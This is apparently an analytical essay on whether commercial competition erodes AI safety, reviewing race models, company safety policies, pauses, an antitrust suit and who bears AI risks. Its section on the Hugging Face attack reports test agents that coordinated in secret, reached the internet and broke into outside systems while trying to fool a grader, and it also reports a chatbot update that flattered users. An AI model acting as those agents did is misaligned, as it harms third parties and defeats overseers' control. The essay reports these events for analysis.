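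The race also harms the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff in this model. In the two-team example, the payoff is 0.5 if both teams keep full safety, but 0.29 if they race with full knowledge of each other. An outsider who would benefit equally from either team's AI has an enmity of zero and would always want full safety. But outsiders have no say in the model, so the danger to them is an external risk.

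### What the model leaves out

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. In the model, the teams also choose once and never respond to events, and there are no customers, courts or regulators.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and how much it does so depends on how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the harm of discovering a close race.

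Ordinary competition for AI customers seems fairly low in decisiveness, since companies keep overtaking each other and several make money at once. But a race to automate AI research might be highly decisive. So it isn't clear whether publishing detailed measurements of each company's progress improves safety, and the answer could change.

Secrecy can also tempt companies to break an agreement to pace themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies see a rival's progress only after a lag, because they use models internally before releasing them. A longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Hiding capabilities may therefore reduce the danger when teams are certain to race, but make it harder for teams to agree not to race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building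 trust.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. In the 2013 model, the danger comes from the winner, who is always ahead. The experiment suggests that a company that has just lost its lead is also worth watching, though unlike companies, people playing a game have no boards, lawyers or reputations to consider.

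### When better safety techniques lead to faster development

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) examine whether better safety techniques always make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, compares these techniques to seatbelts, which may encourage drivers to take slightly more risk. Competition can make this effect much stronger, because a company can use a safety improvement to beat its rivals.

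Suppose a company's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a new technique halves the risk at every level of performance. If the company keeps performance the same, the risk falls to 5 per cent. If it builds a more powerful model with a risk of 8 per cent, it gives up three of the five percentage points of risk reduction. If it keeps increasing performance until the risk is back at 10 per cent, the technique has not made anyone safer.

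The result depends on whether the company could build a more powerful model than it does now. A reckless company may already be building the most powerful model it can, so it gets the full benefit of a safety improvement. A fairly careful company has been holding back, and may respond to the improvement by holding back less. Small improvements can therefore do the most good at the companies that care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation adds that an improvement could raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

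The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research makes more powerful systems feasible. This happens often in AI. For example, the methods that taught chatbots to follow instructions also made them worth buying. When safety research has this effect, even a reckless company could speed up. In the model, competition can completely cancel out a small safety improvement, but a large enough one takes companies to the limit of what they can build, and improvements beyond that point make AI safer.

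In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

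That could explain why executives warn about AI and build it anyway, and why some of them ask for regulation. But the model also gives a reason to doubt the rivalry claim. If one company commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, because they no longer need to go so fast to keep up. This only works if they believe the commitment.

### Shortened tests and withdrawn releases

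In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangers before release. Testers had six months with GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had relatively little time with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

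There is good evidence that testers had less time, but only unnamed insiders have said that competition was the reason. OpenAI could also have done more checking in less time, so the shorter testing period alone doesn't show that its standards fell. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes pressure to deploy before adequate testing as making every other kind of AI risk worse. That mechanism is plausible but needs cases to support it.

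OpenAI responds to its rivals. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Altman declared an internal "code red" and moved resources from other planned products to improve ChatGPT. Competition clearly caused this change, but moving people off other products isn't the same as cutting safety tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the update flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but it had released the update because formal tests and user trials looked good. None of those tests measured flattery. OpenAI partly blamed a training signal based on users' approval. Competition is only a suspected cause, since a company with no competitors might also want users to like its product.

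Elon Musk's xAI had a worse failure that July, when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI removed posts, apologised and blamed a change to the code that had made the bot imitate extremist posts for 16 hours. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, a day after Grok's posts appeared. The timing doesn't show that the launch had anything to do with the fault, though it may make people suspect that xAI was rushing.

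The companies have a motive to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and says OpenAI and Anthropic need steadily better models to justify their expected stock market valuations. This motive makes accusations that they rush more believable, but we can't tell from it which tests a company would have run with more time.

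### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

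Many of these agents' tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents soon worked out the expected answers, but they believed an automated grader would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The agents also broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and into OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's grader didn't check how they had got their answers. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on.

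OpenAI gives several causes. Its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, the agents rarely gave up on a task, and the company had left off safeguards that it uses for its products. It had a system that monitors models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed.

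Competition is only a suspected cause here too. A company in a hurry might well leave monitoring off and restart its tests quickly, but so might a company with no rivals that thought internal tests were harmless. OpenAI does not list competition as a cause. METR's investigators concentrated on what the agents did during about a week in July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

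Amodei argues that the attack should not be treated as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more, at all the major AI companies. We would expect this pattern if competition were making everyone careless, but also if every company used similar training methods that taught models to cheat.

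### The case that competition makes AI safer

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Customers don't want a coding agent that ignores instructions or deletes files, so a company can win them by making its models more reliable. A commenter in *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the 2013 model, similarly objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, in which case a team that dropped every precaution would lose.

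Evidence from other industries is mixed. Rice University's business school describes research in which companies that invested strategically in safety training often saw higher sales, profits and share prices. But *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, which covers more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years, found that those with safe workplaces were significantly less likely to survive. Both findings could be right, because customers may pay more for a supplier whose safety reduces their own risks, but have less reason to pay for preventing injuries to the supplier's workers.

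For AI, this suggests that competition will improve reliability more than it reduces external risk. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, so those customers had little direct reason to leave. The company also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Its customers were therefore getting a much safer version than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Competition for customers would produce that difference, but another reason for it was that OpenAI wanted to find out what the models could do with fewer restrictions.

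Competition might also spread safety practices by example. Amodei expects rivals to copy a careful company, which he calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. The order fits Amodei's claim, but researchers and governments were asking for such policies at the time, so the others might have written them anyway. Companies can also copy a document without copying the practice. Anthropic has now promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. If rivals do the same without a law requiring it, that would be stronger evidence, because this kind of access is burdensome to provide and hard to fake.

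Early release can also expose faults while models are still weak. For example, users noticed a fault in the GPT-4o update within days that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even lead to too little early release. In their model, two companies each choose between releasing a possibly unsafe technology now and testing it privately first. If the technologies are similar and private tests are poor, each company may wait for the other to take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe, although their combined profits would be higher if both released.

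If private tests are good, companies learn little from an early release, but they may still rush to win market share. Sometimes each rushes only because it expects the other to. Companies are most likely to rush when the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, and they stop rushing when the danger is high enough. So this model of competition supports early release only where companies can learn something from real use that they can't learn from tests. It also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more harm. That was true of GPT-4o but wouldn't be true of an AI model with public weights, and the attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI had released the main model responsible.

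### How to tell which way standards are moving

AI agents can become safer per task while causing more incidents overall. If agents misbehave half as often per task but do four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. A company could truthfully advertise the lower rate while the public faced more danger, much as the model of better safety techniques predicts. Anyone judging the industry therefore needs both the rate per task and the total number of incidents.

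| What to measure | If competition lowers standards | If competition raises standards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, allowing for automation and the model's abilities | Shrinks when a rival is about to release | Stays the same or grows |
| Serious faults that more testing would have found | More common in releases made close to a rival's | No more common in those releases |
| Safeguards on models used inside the company | Fall behind those on products | Keep up with those on products |
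| Total harm to people who aren't customers | Rises as companies compete harder | Falls as companies compete harder |
| Rivals' response to one company's costly safeguard | They ignore it or drop their own | They adopt it |

Grades for company practices can help show how competition affects safety standards if the same people award them in the same way every year. Grey and Segerie reproduce the Future of Life Institute's grades for seven AI companies in summer 2025, when none scored above a D for its planning on existential risk. The grades are evidence of low standards, at least in the judgment of the institute, which campaigns for slower development. A single set of grades can't show whether competition was raising or lowering those standards.

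The comparison in the second row of the table would be the most direct test of cause, and it resembles the study of drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. It would need a lot of data. Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary releases and 20 per cent of rushed ones have a serious fault. With 20 releases in each group, we would expect two faulty releases against four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200 in each group, the difference would be 20 against 40, which is hard to explain by chance. Frontier companies don't release that many important models, so researchers would also have to count smaller incidents and near misses, and every company would have to report them the same way.

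METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and that independent investigators look into the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, a central question would be what motivated the agents. To find out whether competition played a part, investigators would also need to see release schedules and ask who decided to skip or shorten a check and what that person expected a rival to do next.

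## Checking whether companies slow down when their own conditions are met

A company that says it races only because it must implies that it would stop if circumstances were different. If the company wrote down its conditions for stopping in advance, outsiders can check whether a condition was met, who decided that it was, and what the company did next. AI companies have published such conditions since 2018, and events in 2026 tested several of them.

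### Promises to stop or give way

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

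This promise is unusually generous, but OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful and how close it is, and seems never to have named one that qualified. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. If OpenAI had believed him and thought Anthropic careful, the promise would arguably have applied. The two companies came closest to combining in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reportedly asked Amodei about a merger. He declined, and there is no public sign that the board had the charter in mind.

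Anthropic made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were adequate.

The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists this revision, dated 14 May 2025, in the version history on its policy page. Anthropic called the change minor, and perhaps it was, but a company that can narrow a standard just before having to meet it will rarely be caught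 breaking it. Anyone checking compliance should therefore also read earlier versions of the policy.

The same page has a smaller example from 2024. Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also made them less frequent.

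### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several policies let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does. Under a footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

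OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under its framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it gave less weight to dangers that people could already get elsewhere.

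These clauses are easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a careless rival's model has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance. If the danger is terrorists, who will use whichever model is least protected, OpenAI adds little risk by relaxing its safeguards, because the terrorists can already use the rival's model. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds its own risk. Letting OpenAI's risk rise from 1 to 9 per cent would then raise the total yearly chance of a disaster from about 11 to 18 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.91), which OpenAI's own clause shouldn't allow.

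If every company has a clause that only requires it to stay slightly better than the least careful company, that company sets the standard for the whole industry.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

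In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under the old promise, a pause depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, but now it also depends on Anthropic's position in the race.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they hadn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness, and some of the strongest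 safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

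I think the best defence of the change is that it was honest. Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always pass, but it says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Publicly admitting that one company can't meet the standard alone is more useful to lawmakers than quietly weakening the standard.

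But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment approached. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had met one of its own thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic also took the rivalry claim for granted, offering no evidence about how rivals would respond to a pause. In Gan's model, they would partly slow down.

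Anthropic made three more revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company already is. Version 3.2 is more substantial because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

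### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under its own 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

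*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That is less than a halt to development, though OpenAI could fairly say that the evidence about Astra was only preliminary. Axios also reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. New rules may be sensible after an accident, but the August pause should be judged by the 2025 version.

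The second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

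OpenAI paused both times without waiting for its rivals to commit to the same. This is good evidence that competition doesn't make a short pause impossible, though executives have said it does. It is much weaker evidence about long pauses, because the two together lasted less than four weeks. Both also followed embarrassing failures, so OpenAI had its reputation to protect as well as the public. A harder test would be whether a company pauses because it forecasts a problem, before anything has gone wrong.

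### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

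He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

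Amodei wants the second step to preserve the American lead over China, which limits how much time the step can gain. If China keeps its present speed, the United States can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead before China catches up. If the United States leads by nine months, the largest recent estimate, and slows to half speed, China catches up after 18 months. In that time American developers do nine months' worth of work and gain nine months for safety. With a three-month lead, they would gain three months.

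Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On these figures, the second step can't provide that unless China slows down too, whether through an agreement, chip controls, or having less American work to copy. The third step therefore matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, although he says the steps needn't happen in order.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Meta, whose chief executive had argued in August against a delay of even a month, wasn't among the four. By 16 September, ABC News was reporting disagreement over a coordinated slowdown (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

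The endorsements weaken the claim that no competitor would ever consider slowing down. But an executive who expects the plan to fail can endorse it and carry on as before, so the companies' later actions are better evidence.

### Objections from Washington, Beijing and critics of the industry

President Trump attacked the slowdown in a series of posts on Truth Social, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both object on the grounds of rivalry between states. This objection has some force against the second step, which binds only democracies. It has less force against the first, because placing an evaluator at Anthropic doesn't speed up China unless secrets leak.

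David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, had made a different objection in October 2025, before the essay appeared. He accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it over its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion, although he wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

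Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the kind of limit companies adopt. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 90. If everyone may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay ahead. If nobody may exceed 105 until safety work reaches some goal, the leader can gain only 5 points while the rival can gain 15 and catch up. A leader that accepts such a ceiling gives up some of its advantage, which it may be trying to protect if it asks only for a limit on speed.

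In November, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so he seems to have accepted part of Karpf's argument by then. Stanton notes that Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI, but that Democrats would control both chambers from January.

China's government has reason to object to the third step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing has condemned those controls for years as an attempt to hold back its development. If it agreed, it would slow down while its rival kept the better chips, and if it suspects the real aim is to preserve American dominance, little in the plan would change its mind. Amodei could reply that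 Washington should keep the controls because they give the United States time to be careful, but that gives Beijing no reason to cooperate.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). That would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. The plaintiffs want a court order to stop the conduct and three times their losses. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), those losses come from subscriptions that are worth less because the products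 improve more slowly.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in the open, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' replies as the acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about the waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

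The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but sincerity may not help the companies much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and only Congress can make that exception.

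This suspicion is reasonable because competitors who coordinate in the name of responsibility can easily protect themselves and harm the public. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an agreement in which the people breathing the smog would have had no part. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

Still, the plaintiffs have a lot to prove. Companies can praise an idea without agreeing to carry it out, and they may lawfully do similar things for separate reasons. OpenAI's August pause came before the essay. Courts are also more tolerant of shared safety standards than of agreements to limit output, so an agreement on a common test for dangerous models would be easier to defend than one on a common speed. Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work is probably the most awkward evidence for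 the companies. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

The suit shows a conflict between antitrust law and coordinated slowdowns that will remain after the case ends. In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it trusts the others to do the same, so the obvious solution is for a company to tell its rivals, "I will slow down if you do." Under antitrust law, that statement can be evidence of an illegal agreement, so a company that cites the law as its reason for not coordinating has a valid concern.

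A company has less of an excuse for not asking the government to act. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation, and American law generally protects lobbying, even when competitors do it together. Congress could pass an exemption or a rule that binds everyone. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence, and federal officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover an agreement to pace AI development.

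### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic has started on the first step. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access, working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

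METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since leaked methods would undermine pacing, but a company protecting trade secrets would say the same. METR was at least allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and how they affected its findings. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR is free to end the arrangement.

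Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

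This is close to the harder test that OpenAI's pauses didn't provide, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. But it announced no condition beforehand, so nobody can say whether the delay was as long as the danger required. Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary late project. It would help to know how Anthropic used its computers during the delay, because using them to improve existing models would offset some of the slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how a company allocates its computing power, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the company's agents.

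Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trains such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days in which the model can help build its successor, a 60-day wait leaves 30, and a 90-day wait leaves none. A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up, since 14 days would be half of a 28-day cycle.

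Debate over the second step has turned to measurements. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the logarithm of a figure called perplexity. A model that on average gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki proposed that each company individually commit not to pass certain limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a ceiling would bind the leading company first. Individual commitments may also reduce the antitrust risk, though rivals that adopt the same numbers one after another could still look coordinated.

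Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and keep making its models more capable.

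Limits on computing power have problems too. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. A pacing rule with the same threshold would miss some of the models it was meant to slow.

Two rivals publishing data they normally keep secret is progress that would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. But neither company's limits yet bind the other, and no government requires them. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". His one condition for Anthropic to stop altogether is that it comes to believe nobody can build AI safely. That depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, so no outsider could show that the condition had been met.

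### Promises and conduct

| Promise | Condition | Event | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: help a rival instead of competing | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI named no such rival | Kept competing |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training or delay release | Safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Tests became ambiguous and the highest safeguards looked out of reach | Added safeguards in 2025, dropped the promise in February 2026 |
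| OpenAI, 2025: halt development | A model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards | Early evidence in August 2026 that Astra might have | Paused some training for two weeks |
| Anthropic, February 2026: delay development | It leads the race and the risk is significant | Karpf and others judged it ahead by September | Delayed one model by at least six weeks, without citing this condition |
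| Anthropic, September 2026: admit embedded evaluators | None | METR's team began work by October | Gave access, but redacted much of the key evidence |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | The model advances the frontier | Next model's pretraining delayed | Not yet tested |

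## Listing who gains, who is exposed and who pays for harm

AI companies have made many promises about preventing harm but have said much less about who will pay if they fail to prevent it. To find out, we can make a table for a deployment with a row for every group it affects, including people who never use the product.

### How to draw up the account

Each entry should describe what a group gains or risks from the deployment, compared with what would have happened without it. The same person can belong to several groups. For example, an Anthropic engineer may own shares, live near a data centre and fall victim to a cyberattack like anyone else.

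Labeling each entry as a measurement or a forecast helps, because a huge forecast benefit can outweigh a small measured harm on paper. A company's valuation is a mixture of the two. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, but they were mostly paying for profits it had not yet made.

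Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers pay it at least $100,000 a year. Once the company is listed, its seven co-founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

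The figures for other groups are weaker and mostly cover AI in general. Economists at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, though others doubt that AI was the main cause. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones. In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches, attackers had used AI in 16 per cent of cases. Porcaro (2026) says in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that OpenAI's agents caused at least four breaches in the Hugging Face incident.

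In the table, M marks a measurement or an estimate from data, and F marks a forecast.

| Group | Benefit | Exposure | Say in the decision | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and staff | $965 billion valuation (M for the price, F for the profits behind it) | Loss of investment or job (F) | Large, especially for founders | Sell the shares, resign or sue |
| Paying users | Enough for 11,900 customers to pay $100,000 a year (M) | Mistakes by agents (M), larger failures (F) | Can refuse to buy | Contract, often with limits on liability |
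| Non-users | New medicines, cheaper goods (F) | Catastrophic risk (F) | National elections | Sue and prove fault |
| Workers | Faster work for some (M), new jobs (F) | 13% relative fall in some young people's employment (M, cause disputed) | Little, except through unions | Unemployment benefits, usually no claim on the developer |
| Residents near data centres | Local taxes and jobs (F until built) | Bills, noise and pollution (M in some places) | Planning rules and local votes | Planning appeals, nuisance suits |
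| Victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Better defences (F) | AI used in 16% of surveyed breaches (M) | None | Sue the attacker, or perhaps the developer |
| People in countries without frontier companies | 14% use AI in poorer countries (M) | Catastrophic risk (F) | Almost none | Sue abroad, which few can afford |
| Future people | Longer and richer lives (F) | Never existing, or living under lasting tyranny (F) | None | None |

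The people whose gains are best measured also have the most control. An investor who thinks Anthropic is reckless can sell their shares, but someone in Kenya can't opt out of the risk. Catastrophic risks are easy to leave off the list because most of the entries for them are forecasts, but the promised cures are also forecasts.

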